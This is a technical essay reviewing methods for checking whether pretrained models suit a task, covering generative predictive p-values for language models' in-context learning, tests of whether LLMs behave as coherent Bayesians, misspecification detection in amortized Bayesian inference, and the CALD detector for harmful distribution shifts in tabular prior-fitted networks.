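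Nobody can inspect this library, and it may not exist. But if a model treats its examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, Bruno de Finetti's theorem guarantees that its predictions equal an average over some hidden *f*. Jesson and colleagues assume that a language model meets this condition, at least approximately. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), transformers trained for the purpose can approximate Bayesian inference, but researchers have found that general-purpose language models are sensitive to the order of their examples.

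### An imagined dataset in place of a parameter

Suppose someone has lost the formula for the coin model and can only get from it the probability that the next toss will be heads. After three heads, that probability is 0.74. She generates a toss with that probability, adds it to the record, gets the new probability, and continues for several hundred tosses. In about 80% of such runs, the record settles near 80% heads, and in the other 20% it settles near 50%. These proportions of runs match the posterior probabilities of the bent and the fair coin, so one long run can be used as one draw from the posterior.

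Joseph Doob proved a general version of this in 1949. If an explanation is drawn from the prior and observations are then generated from it, the model's expected value for almost any numerical feature of the explanation converges to the true value as observations accumulate. The main condition is that different explanations must produce different data. Jesson and colleagues use the theorem to prove that a check based on infinitely long imagined datasets gives exactly the same p-value as a posterior predictive check. Since infinite datasets are impossible to generate, they use finite ones and call the result the *generative predictive p-value*. They leave the size of the resulting error to future work.

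The procedure has five steps:

1. Put *n* worked examples of the task in the prompt, and keep some others aside for testing.
2. Have the model write further examples, each with a query and an answer, and add each one to the prompt. The result is a completed context *C*.
3. Have the model write *n* more examples, each from the same context *C*. These form the replicated dataset *x*′.
4. Compute the discrepancy *D* for the replicated data and for the held-out examples, given *C*.
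5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *M* times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data have the larger discrepancy, with ties included:

p = Pr( *D*(*x*′, *C*) ≥ *D*(held-out examples, *C*) )

If it falls below a chosen threshold, the check flags the task as one the model can't do.

In their experiments with text, Jesson and colleagues used 20 repetitions, 10 imagined examples and up to 64 examples in the prompt. At the longest prompt, the model must generate 20 × (10 + 64) = 1,480 examples and also score the replicated and held-out data. This is far too much work for classifying one film review. But the check applies to the task rather than to a single query, so a company with a million reviews to classify would only need to run it once. For the same reason, it cannot detect one odd review among the million.

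With 20 repetitions, the p-value also moves in steps of 0.05, so thresholds of "below 0.05" and "below 0.01" both raise an alarm only when the p-value is zero. If the model suits the task and the held-out data are equally likely to take any rank among the 20 replicated datasets, a false alarm occurs one time in 21. Reducing that rate to 1% would take 99 repetitions, or 7,326 generated examples.

### Two discrepancies

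Jesson and colleagues tried two discrepancies, both of which are the average of −log p per token, or the logarithm of perplexity. The *marginal* version computes it given only the original *n* examples, and the *completed* version given the completed context, which stands in for a single explanation. The marginal version doesn't need the imagined examples, but at the longest prompt this saves only 200 of the 1,480.

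They can give very different results when there is uncertainty about what the task is. Jesson and colleagues compare two models that both predict the next number with a standard normal distribution. Under the first, all the numbers lie within about 0.01 of some centre, but the location of that centre is uncertain. Under the second, the centre is known to be near 0, but the numbers scatter widely around it. The test point is 0.5.

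With the marginal discrepancy, both models get a p-value of 0.62, the probability that a standard normal draw lies at least 0.5 from zero. With the completed discrepancy, the second model still gets about 0.62, but the first gets about 0.006 because most of its possible centres are too far from 0.5 to have produced that value. The first model's uncertainty is epistemic, so more examples would reduce it.

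The completed discrepancy can therefore also reveal that a prompt contains too few examples. When Jesson and colleagues tested it on curves of a familiar kind, lower p-values went with larger prediction errors, but this was not so for the marginal version. Some of these alarms are false under the researchers' definition, which counts a model as capable of a task if it would succeed with unlimited examples, even if the prompt has only four. A user who needs a reliable answer now would probably still want the alarm.

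The marginal version tends to miss unsuitable models when the prompt is short, because predictions based on few examples are vague enough to cover almost any data. The models with too few clusters passed in a similar way, by widening their clusters. In one of the paper's examples, the mismatch became apparent only after the model had seen 100 points.

### Experiments on curves, pictures and text

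In the first experiment, the researchers built a transformer with the design of Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model, and trained it from scratch on 8,000 sets of noisy points around random curves. They then tested it on 200 new sets of the kind it was trained on and 200 from a different family of curves. The tests used 2 to 200 points in the prompt, 200 generated points and 40 repetitions. Both discrepancies distinguished the two kinds at all five thresholds tried, from 0.01 to 0.5. With the marginal discrepancy, the false-alarm rate was close to the threshold, as it should be.

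A related test offers the best evidence that imagined data can replace a draw from the posterior. The researchers trained a transformer on data from a polynomial regression for which the exact posterior predictive p-value is computable. The generative p-values resembled the exact ones for the marginal discrepancy with two imagined points, and came close to the exact ones for a discrepancy that uses the explanation with 100. But because the transformer was trained on data from that same regression, it could be expected to approximate the regression well.

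The picture experiment used a similar model trained on images of house numbers, shrunk to 8 by 8 grey pixels, and tested it on handwritten digits and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy at telling familiar from unfamiliar tasks was above two thirds at every threshold. If the three datasets were equally represented, that is a low bar, because flagging every task as unfamiliar would score exactly two thirds. Training on house numbers and testing on photographs is also easier than the reverse, as Nalisnick's group had found.

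The text experiment used Llama-2 7B as Meta had trained it. No one outside Meta knows exactly what was in its training data, so the researchers sorted tasks by how well the model did them. Llama-2 was much better than guessing on SST2, where it labels film reviews as positive or negative, and on AG News, where it sorts news items into four topics. It was barely better than guessing on RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on a medical dataset, where it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. In one medical pair, both questions asked how dementia could disturb the autonomic nervous system. The right answer was "similar", but the model answered "different" half the time.

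The p-values for the two kinds of task were clearly separated at every prompt length, from 4 to 64 examples. Jesson and colleagues show the detection rates only as curves. The most precise figure in their text is that accuracy with the completed discrepancy was above 0.5 at every threshold. The marginal version raised fewer false alarms, while the completed version caught more of the tasks that Llama-2 couldn't do. Overall, the completed version with a threshold of 0.05 was the most accurate.

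This ranking did not hold for a second language model, Google's Gemma-2 9B. With Gemma, the completed discrepancy had a high false-alarm rate regardless of prompt length, and only the marginal discrepancy clearly separated film reviews from medical question pairs. A user with a third model would not know in advance which discrepancy to trust. The false alarms may have occurred because Gemma's generated examples were too similar to one another, though the paper does not test this. That similarity would make the replicated data easy to predict from the completed context, so real reviews would look surprising by comparison.

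### Does a good fit mean the model can do the task?

The p-value measures whether real examples look like the ones the model generates, but Jesson and colleagues use it to predict something different, whether the model will answer correctly. Analysis of the formula gives some reasons to doubt this use, though these are not experimental results.

Because the discrepancy averages over every token in the query and the answer, long queries can hide a mismatch in the answers. Suppose each query has 49 tokens and each answer has one. The model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 95%, but it is right only half the time. The real answers then have an average −log p of 1.52, compared with 0.20 for answers the model generates itself. Spread over 50 tokens, this gap of 1.32 shrinks to 0.026. If the average for each text has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 64 texts has a standard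 deviation of 0.06, so the gap is less than half a standard deviation and easy to miss. If the discrepancy counted only the answers, the gap would be about 16 standard deviations.

Scoring only the answers would not help with a model whose probabilities show that it is guessing. Suppose it gives "similar" and "different" a probability of 50% each for every pair. Each answer then has a −log p of 0.69, whether it comes from the real data or from the model, so the discrepancies are always tied and the p-value is 1. If the real labels are evenly balanced, checking their overall frequency won't reveal a fault either. A person who can tell similar questions from different ones would know that the labels depend on the questions, but the model doesn't include that knowledge.

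The check may have flagged the medical question pairs because Llama-2 was confidently wrong on some of them. It may also have responded mostly to the queries, if real medical questions differ from the ones Llama-2 writes. With two datasets on each side, Llama-2's ability could easily coincide with how ordinary the text is. A better test would use ordinary text with a difficult question, such as whether a film review contains an odd or even number of letters. A model that guessed each answer half the time would probably pass the check and get half the answers wrong.

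Since the check requires held-out examples with their answers, the user could instead count how many the model gets right. With 64 held-out examples and two possible answers, a model that guesses gets about 32 right, give or take 4, while a model with 90% accuracy gets about 58. Counting needs only 64 answers from the model to tell the two apart, whereas the check needs 1,480 generated examples. The paper's experiments do not compare the check with this count. The p-value is more useful for open-ended tasks, such as explaining a diagnosis to a patient, where many answers are acceptable and marking them is expensive.

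The check will also miss unfamiliar data that are very predictable, as an alarm for high perplexity does. *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari) addresses this for normalizing flows, which are generative models that turn data into simple noise through reversible steps. The method tests whether the noise has the right distribution instead of relying on the likelihood. Something similar may be possible for language models, for example by also flagging p-values near 1.

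### Are language models Bayesian enough?

Six months before the generative predictive p-value appeared, another paper had challenged the assumption behind it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have the *martingale property*, which every exchangeable model must have. It means that the prediction for an observation does not depend on how far ahead the observation is:

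p(next observation = *z* given the data) = p(observation *k* steps ahead = *z* given the data)

The coin model has this property. After three heads, its probability of heads is 0.74. Adding a simulated head to the data raises the probability to 0.76, and adding a simulated tail lowers it to 0.69. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.74 × 0.76 + 0.26 × 0.69, which is again 0.74. Simulated tosses contain no new information, so they can't shift the prediction on average.

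Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trial of a headache drug. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its prediction for patient 51 may change, on average, merely because it first generated results for patients 52 to 100. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

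The researchers had models continue three kinds of synthetic data: yes-or-no outcomes with a fixed probability, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about patients. In the texts, half the patients had a symptom, and a disease affected 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without it. One test compared the average outcome early and late in the continuation. Another checked whether an outcome was as strongly related to the next one as to later ones. They compared the results with the range that a proper Bayesian model would produce.

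On the yes-or-no data, with 50 real outcomes, most models passed when they continued the sequence for 25 steps, though GPT-4 failed at two of the three probabilities. Failures were more frequent at 100 steps. On the normal data, with 100 real numbers and 50 generated ones, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 passed this test but deviated from the Bayesian model in other settings. On the texts about patients, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

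A third test measured epistemic uncertainty by how much each model's continuations differed from one another. These differences should shrink at a known rate as the real data accumulate. For Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5, they shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on the yes-or-no data because OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions.

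Later work sometimes overstates these results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a consistent drift in GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral, but Llama-2 and Mistral mostly passed on short yes-or-no sequences. Length matters partly because departures from the pattern accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing at each step, it departs at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones.

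The proof for the generative predictive p-value requires an exactly Bayesian model, so for real language models the p-value is at best an approximation. The experiment with text added 10 imagined examples, which is a short continuation after a prompt of 64 examples but a long one after a prompt of four. The replicated examples don't lengthen this continuation, because the model writes each of them from the same completed context. Falck's group tested numbers and simple synthetic records, so their results may not carry over to film reviews.

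A model could pass their tests and still not be Bayesian. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, prove that the martingale property fixes only the average of the posterior, while predictions about several observations at once depend on its whole shape. Suppose each of four components has a 10% chance of failing. If that figure is certain, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, but all four fail together 6.5 times in 10,000. A predictive check compares whole datasets, so it depends on these joint predictions.

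They also construct a model that has the martingale property but is sensitive to order. It starts with a 50% probability of heads, which the first toss moves by 12.5 points and the second by 6.25, up for heads and down for tails. The probability is 56.25% after heads then tails, but 43.75% after tails then heads. Imagined tosses never shift the average prediction, but a Bayesian who believed that order was irrelevant would give the same probability in both cases.

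### Averaging, prompting and training for coherence

One reply to Falck and colleagues is that exact coherence is the wrong standard. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the order of examples changes a model's predictions, and measure how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose the correct probability is 70%, and a model gives 60% when it reads the examples in one order and 80% in the other. The two predictions average to the correct 70%, but picking one order at random adds about 0.036 bits of expected loss per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using a single order always equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative amount that averaging would remove.

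They then compared predictions from two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with exact Bayesian predictions. After 256 examples, the extra loss on yes-or-no data was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model and 0.011 for the 14B one. On data with four possible outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022. For these figures, the researchers mixed 1% even guessing into the predictions to avoid probabilities of zero. When continuing pairs of numbers with a linear relation, the 7B model had a larger extra loss, but it fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100.

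These results are reassuring for predicting the next example, but the generative predictive p-value needs whole sequences, and the extra loss adds up with each step. At 0.02 bits per step, the loss over 10 imagined examples is 0.2 bits, which is probably harmless. Over 100 examples it is 2 bits, enough to make a typical Bayesian sequence four times less probable under the language model than it should be. This assumes a constant loss per step, but the loss may grow when the model conditions on its own output.

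Another reply is that the drift may be temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a language model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in view. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. To shorten this phase, the researchers put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, obtained by asking the model the question in the usual way. They also fine-tuned the model so that its predictions for early answers matched its predictions for later ones. Both methods reduced the drift in Llama and in a second model, OLMo-3-7B.

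However, a stable answer isn't necessarily good. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and expected calibration error on TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad knowledge exam, and on CommonsenseQA.

| How the model answered | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, TinyMMLU | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, in the usual way | 61.2% | 78.0% | 0.246 | 0.107 |
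| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 50.0% | 0.176 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 78.0% | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 77.0% | 0.157 | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gave when asked once. The seeds restored its accuracy but improved calibration on one exam and worsened it on the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration, and note that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. They also had the model answer the same question repeatedly, whereas computing the p-value also requires it to generate new questions.

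The most recent evidence, from a 2026 paper by Filbry and colleagues, concerns models that reason at length before answering. In one game, the model classifies fictional proteins from the results of fictional experiments. The game fixes the prior and the probabilities that link results to proteins, so the correct posterior can be computed. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, modern models computed the posterior exactly in the simpler version and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posterior even in versions where it has no exact formula.

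This makes the 2024 results look dated as evidence of what language models can do with probabilities, but it doesn't show that the generative predictive p-value works. A model can apply Bayes' rule to a stated prior even if its own token-by-token predictions don't form a coherent whole. Reasoning also makes the p-value harder to compute, because the probability of an answer then depends on the reasoning that came before it. The exact value would be an average over every line of reasoning the model might have taken. No one seems to have published a test of the p-value on a reasoning model, or on any language model newer than Gemma-2.

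If a reasoning model can write a statistical model of the task as code, an ordinary posterior predictive check will work on that code. The check would test the written model and not the language model that wrote it, which is enough if the user relies only on the code's predictions.

For a language model that answers directly, a designer could avoid the Bayesian assumption by using the p-value as the score in a rank-based alarm, with lower values counting as more suspicious. The alarm's usual limit on false alarms would then hold even if the model's predictions violated the rules of probability. At the settings of the Llama-2 experiment, the designer would have to generate 1,480 examples for each reference task, or 146,520 for 99 tasks that the model is known to do well, and repeat the work for each new version of the model.

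## Can an alarm tell harmful shifts from harmless ones?

Some pretrained networks, unlike language models, learn only from simulated data. Their assumptions are in the simulator's code, so an analyst can run the simulator and compare its output with new data.

Such a comparison can show that the data have changed, but not whether the change matters. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, a model's accuracy may fall, stay the same or even rise. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than a set margin, and harmless otherwise.

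### Networks trained on simulations

Conventional Bayesian software computes the posterior from scratch for each dataset, often with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of samples from the posterior. *Amortized Bayesian inference* instead uses a neural network trained once on simulated datasets. The network then outputs an approximate posterior for any new dataset almost instantly. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, mention a project with more than a million datasets, for which MCMC would have taken years.

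The coin example shows how the training works. The simulator picks a fair or a bent coin at random and tosses it three times. The network receives the tosses and outputs a probability *q* for each kind of coin, and training adjusts its weights to minimise

loss = average over simulations of −log *q*(true kind given the tosses)

About 80% of the simulated records with three heads come from a bent coin, so the loss on those records is lowest when the network outputs 80%. This is also the posterior probability from Bayes' theorem, which nobody has to compute to train the network.

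*Prior-fitted networks* apply the same idea to prediction. As Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell explain in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), the simulator makes up a whole task at each training step, with random rules that generate a table of data and a label for each row. The network receives some rows with their labels and predicts the labels of others:

loss = average over simulated tables of −log *q*(label of a new row given its features and the labelled rows)

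This loss is lowest when the network's output equals the posterior predictive distribution. TabPFN and TabICL, two leading networks of this kind, learned from millions of synthetic tables. They take a labelled table and some unlabelled rows as input and predict the missing labels in one pass, by in-context learning. Recent versions have 29 million and 58 million parameters, far fewer than language models have.

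Training determines the network's output only for data that the simulator produces reasonably often. Suppose the simulated records have 100 tosses each, and a user enters a record with 20 heads. Fewer than one in a billion simulated records has so few heads, so the network has probably never trained on one. Under the model, Bayes' theorem still gives a definite answer, that the coin is almost certainly fair, but the network might output that answer or any other.

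*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which documents open-source software for amortized inference, contrasts this method with MCMC. An MCMC sampler that converges returns the posterior that follows from the assumed model, even if the model describes reality badly. An amortized network's output, however, may not correspond to any valid Bayesian update of that model.

Schmitt and colleagues measured this problem with a model of quick two-way decisions, in which evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches a threshold. They compared the network's posteriors with MCMC posteriors for the same model and data, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. On data from the simulator, the median distance was 0.25. It rose to 2.66 when 10% of the responses were fast guesses, which inattentive people might make, and to 0.55 when 10% were unusually slow instead.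 Both methods used the same unsuitable model, so the distance leaves out any error in the model and measures only the network's additional departure from Bayes' theorem.

Prior-fitted networks are trained only on tasks where the labelled rows and the rows to predict come from the same process. Their accuracy can therefore fall without warning when new rows differ from the labelled ones, as Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*.

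### The summaries determine which faults are visible

An amortized network usually first compresses each dataset into a few numbers, called summaries, which a second network turns into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. Real datasets that the simulator could not have produced then often have summaries that are rare among simulated data.

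To compare real and simulated summaries, they use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a measure of similarity that is high for points close together and near zero for points far apart:

MMD² = (average similarity within the real summaries) + (average similarity within the simulated summaries) − 2 × (average similarity between real and simulated summaries)

If both sets follow the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. To set a threshold, the analyst simulates many sets of the same size as the real one, computes the MMD for each, and takes the 95th percentile. Like a test for prior-data conflict, this method compares real data with the prior predictive distribution, but the statistic is learned during training. Schmitt and colleagues consider posterior predictive checks less reliable for these networks, because the replicated data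 would come from a posterior that the network may have got wrong.

The first experiment applied the test to a simple problem, estimating the two mean coordinates of 100 points in a plane. The test detected a wrong prior whether the network used two summaries or four, but it detected a wrong noise level only with four.

A short calculation explains the difference. Two summaries are just enough to store the two averages, which are all the network needs for its estimates. Under the simulator, each average has a variance of 1 + 1/100 = 1.01, with 1 from the prior and 1/100 from the noise. If the true noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, the variance is 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 1.01. If the true means have twice the assumed standard deviation, the variance is 4.01. Evans and Moshonov described this division, in which the sufficient statistic (here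 the two averages) is used to test the prior and the remaining data are used to test the likelihood. With four summaries, the network has room for some of the remaining data.

The wrong noise level barely affected the estimates of the network with two summaries, but it led to larger errors in the network with four. A fault can distort the estimates only if it changes the summaries, and Schmitt and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between detecting misspecification and being robust to it.

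The size of the MMD is also a poor guide to the size of the error. In another experiment, the networks were trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 to estimate their style, such as their slant. One network also received the identity of each digit. For ordinary digits, its MMD was 0.026 and its error was 0.124. For digits 0 to 4 in extreme styles, the MMD was 0.165 and the error was 0.896. The test detected both these extreme styles and the unfamiliar digit 9, but the 9 had an MMD fifteen times as high, at 2.470, and a smaller error of 0.693.

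In a more realistic test, Schmitt and colleagues examined a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. They tested the detector on data from three altered versions of the model, each missing one component. With five simulated epidemics at a time, it detected all three almost every time. With one epidemic, its detection rates were 99.8%, 79% and 63%. The real German data passed the test easily, and the researchers concluded that the model was well specified. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had only one real epidemic to test, and with one simulated epidemic the detector missed the version without a "carrier" stage 37% of the time.

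Kühmichel and colleagues now treat such checks as an essential part of amortized inference. They recommend comparing the summaries of real data with those of simulated data, using the MMD or any other outlier score. Their rule of thumb is to use at least two to four times as many summaries as unknown parameters. In the example with two means, that would be four to eight summaries, which is enough to reveal the wrong noise level but could also let it affect the estimates.

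One suggestion is to correct the posterior after a dataset is flagged. If the likelihood is computable, the analyst can reweight the network's samples to match the model's true posterior more closely. This corrects the network's approximation but doesn't fix a wrong model. Another option is to add outliers to the simulated training data, which makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean data.

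### Forcing a network to change its predictions

A prior-fitted network needs a different check. Its simulator is so varied that a user's table as a whole will probably look ordinary, and the likelier problem is that new rows differ from the labelled ones. Nguyen and colleagues designed a detector for this, called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement). It needs no labels for the new rows. For each batch of them, CALD works as follows:

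1. The user puts labelled rows into the network's input as usual, and sets aside other labelled rows from the same source as an *anchor set*.
2. The network predicts a label for each row in the batch, and CALD records these predictions.
3. CALD trains the network's decoder, the last layers that turn internal features into label probabilities, for 50 steps. The training rewards correct labels on the anchor set and *disagreement* on the batch, which means giving probability to labels other than the recorded ones.
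4. CALD notes the *anchor loss*, the average of −log *q*(true label) on the anchor set after this training. It then restores the original decoder.
5. An alarm goes off if the anchor loss is lower than nearly all of those from 50 reference batches of familiar data that went through the same steps.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign. If the batch lies in a different part of the network's feature space from the anchor set, the decoder can change its answers on the batch without spoiling its answers on the anchor set. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the decoder can't do this, and the anchor loss stays high.

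Suppose a decoder has two weights, both starting at 2, and "yes" is the right answer for every anchor row. The anchor rows use only the first weight, so the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and the anchor loss is 0.13. The recorded prediction for the batch is also "yes". If the batch uses the first weight too, the two goals push that weight in opposite directions. It settles at 0, where "yes" has a probability of 50% and the anchor loss is 0.69. If the batch uses the second weight instead, it can fall while the first keeps rising, so the anchor loss drops below 0.13.

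In a real decoder, the conflict is a matter of degree. If *g*ₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss, *g*ₑ the gradient of the disagreement term and *η* the learning rate, then for each training step

change in anchor loss ≈ −*η* × ( |*g*ₐ|² + *g*ₐ · *g*ₑ )

The product *g*ₐ · *g*ₑ should be strongly negative for familiar batches and close to zero for very unfamiliar ones.

### Results on 14 datasets

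Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets. Half the datasets were ordinary tables, and half were images or texts that another pretrained network had converted into numbers. Each had a natural shift, such as tissue slides from a hospital outside the original group, or forest plots above 3,000 metres when the original plots were between 2,000 and 2,500. Seven of the shifts were harmful and seven benign. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that the detector raised false alarms on 5% of 128-row batches with no shift.

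The table gives the average rates for CALD and six of the other detectors.

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD between old and new features | 94% | 83% |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new | 89% | 91% |
| Distance to the nearest labelled rows | 86% | 86% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
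| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The first three detectors test whether the data have changed. They catch most harmful shifts, but mainly because they go off at nearly every shift. The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row lies from each class, after allowing for how unusual the row is overall. It raises fewer false alarms but misses a third of the harmful shifts. GradOrth, which measures how much of a row's features lies along the main directions of the familiar data, performs similarly.

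CALD with TabICL has the best combination of rates. It detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts, and 71% on the last, in which heart patients from Hungary replaced patients from Cleveland. CALD with TabPFN detected only 19% of the Hungarian batches. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to show subtle shifts.

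However, CALD has only a small advantage over the simplest detector, which uses the network's highest predicted probability and needs no extra computation. That detector caught as many harmful shifts as CALD with TabICL. CALD's advantage on benign shifts comes entirely from one dataset, Adult Income, in which census records of women replaced those of men. The simple detector always raised an alarm there, but CALD never did. On the other six benign datasets, CALD with TabICL raised slightly more false alarms, 50% against 48%.

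CALD raised false alarms on nearly all batches from two datasets with harmless shifts. Bank contains telemarketing calls from before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and CALD raised alarms on at least 98% of the later batches. In Diabetes, the shift was from emergency patients to patients with planned admissions. CALD raised alarms on at least 92% of the planned-admission batches, although TabPFN was 2.3 percentage points more accurate on them than on the emergency patients.

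Bank may not be a false alarm. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the 4.8-point margin that separates harmful shifts from benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues derived that margin from the sampling error in 1,280 test cases, not from how large a drop a user can tolerate. With ten times as many cases, the margin would be 1.5 points. If the measured drops stayed the same, four of the seven benign shifts, including Bank, would then count as harmful.

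### Novelty is not harm

The false alarms on Diabetes have a deeper cause. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, when the new data contain only kinds of cases that also occur in the familiar data,

drop in accuracy = average over familiar data of (*r* − 1) × *e*

Here *r* is a case's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the familiar data, and *e* is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases the model gets right add nothing to this average, however much their frequency changes.

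Suppose a clinic sees three kinds of patient. Kinds A and B each make up 45% of the total, and the model is always right about them. Kind C makes up 10%, and the model is always wrong about them. If the mix changes to 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, 35 percentage points have moved from B to A, but accuracy is still 90%. If the original mix instead changes to 45% A, 35% B and 20% C, only 10 points have moved, from B to C, but accuracy falls to 80%. A detector that measures the size of the change would rank the harmless shift above the harmful one.

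CALD's anchor loss has the same problem, because it depends on all the features of the batch, not just on the cases the model gets wrong. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss on Diabetes was 0.35 lower for shifted batches than for familiar ones. On the tissue slides it was only 0.07 lower, although accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

A controlled experiment with two classes of simulated points shows when CALD can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. As the researchers rotated the boundary between the classes, accuracy fell and CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1. Sliding the points along the boundary did not affect accuracy. CALD stayed near chance for a slide of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1.

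Accuracy can even rise on very unfamiliar rows. TabPFN bases each prediction on the labelled rows that most resemble the new one. If none resemble it, TabPFN may predict something like an average over the whole table, which would be nearly the same for every such row. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happened on both Adult Income and the forest data. In the 1994 census, a constant prediction of "low income" was right more often for women than for men, and accuracy rose by about 9 points. On the forest plots above 3,000 metres, where different trees grow, accuracy fell by 84 points. The theory behind this explanation covers networks with a single attention layer, but TabPFN has many.

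Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no detector based on features alone can track harm perfectly. Their formula is not quite enough to prove this, because if the model keeps making mistakes on the same kinds of cases, labelled familiar data could be used to build a detector for those cases. But the relation between inputs and labels can also change, as it does for loan applications in a recession. A detector that has only the applications must give identical batches the same score before and during the recession, even though the model's accuracy differs.

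A proposed second signal is meant to reduce CALD's false alarms. It is the average probability that the network gives to the true labels in the anchor set, minus the average probability that it gives to its top prediction for each input in the new batch. CALD would raise an alarm only if this drop in confidence were also large, so the second signal could remove alarms but never add any. The drop in confidence estimates the drop in accuracy only if the network's confidence still matches its accuracy on the new data. Checking that requires labels for the new data, which CALD was meant to work without.

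### What the guarantees cover

CALD sets its threshold in the same way as the rank-based alarm, so it has the same kind of limit on false alarms. For a test at level *α* with *K* reference batches, Nguyen and colleagues state the limit as

false-alarm rate ≤ *α* + 1/(*K* + 1)

For a 5% test with 50 reference batches, this limit is 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. It is slightly tighter for the exact rule they analyse, which raises the alarm only if the new anchor loss is below the third lowest of the 50. That happens at most 3 times in 51, or about 6%.

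Both limits hold only for batches with no shift, so neither protects against alarms on benign shifts. Both also require the user to fix all of CALD's settings in advance. In the main comparison, the researchers instead chose a learning rate for each dataset with a rule that used known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate gives similar detection on average, with false-alarm rates on unshifted data close to the theoretical limit.

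The choice of learning rate may still have made CALD look better on benign shifts than it is. In four cases, the rule found no stable setting and fell back on the smallest learning rate. These were Adult Income with both networks, Folktables (census data from different states) with TabPFN, and CelebA (photographs of faces) with TabICL. They are also the four benign cases in which CALD raised the fewest false alarms. In all four, the anchor loss was usually higher for shifted batches than for familiar ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These higher losses did not trigger CALD because it responds only to low ones. On Adult Income, the anchor loss separated shifted batches from familiar ones perfectly, so a version that also responded to high losses would probably have raised a false alarm every time.

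A separate theorem concerns detection. It gives conditions under which the anchor loss is lower, on average, for shifted batches:

average loss on familiar batches − average loss on shifted batches ≥ *Tη*(*γ* − *εB*) − (a term of order *T*²*η*²)

*T* is the number of training steps, and *γ* measures how strongly the two training goals conflict on familiar data. *ε* is the greatest overlap between the features of any anchor row and any new row, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. *B* combines several constants. The theorem is useful only if *ε* is less than *γ*/*B*, because only then is the first term positive. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks and found that none met the condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the shifts in their experiments.

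The mechanism behind the theorem has better support. The researchers measured the conflict between the two gradients during training and found it weaker on shifted batches in nine of the ten benchmarks, as the theory predicts. The difference was smallest or reversed for the heart patients and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Those were also the two benchmarks where the anchor loss barely differed between familiar and shifted batches. These measurements used TabPFN with a fixed learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate seems to matter a great deal, at least for CIFAR-10, because CALD with TabPFN detected every shifted batch of that dataset in the main comparison, where the learning rate was chosen for the dataset.

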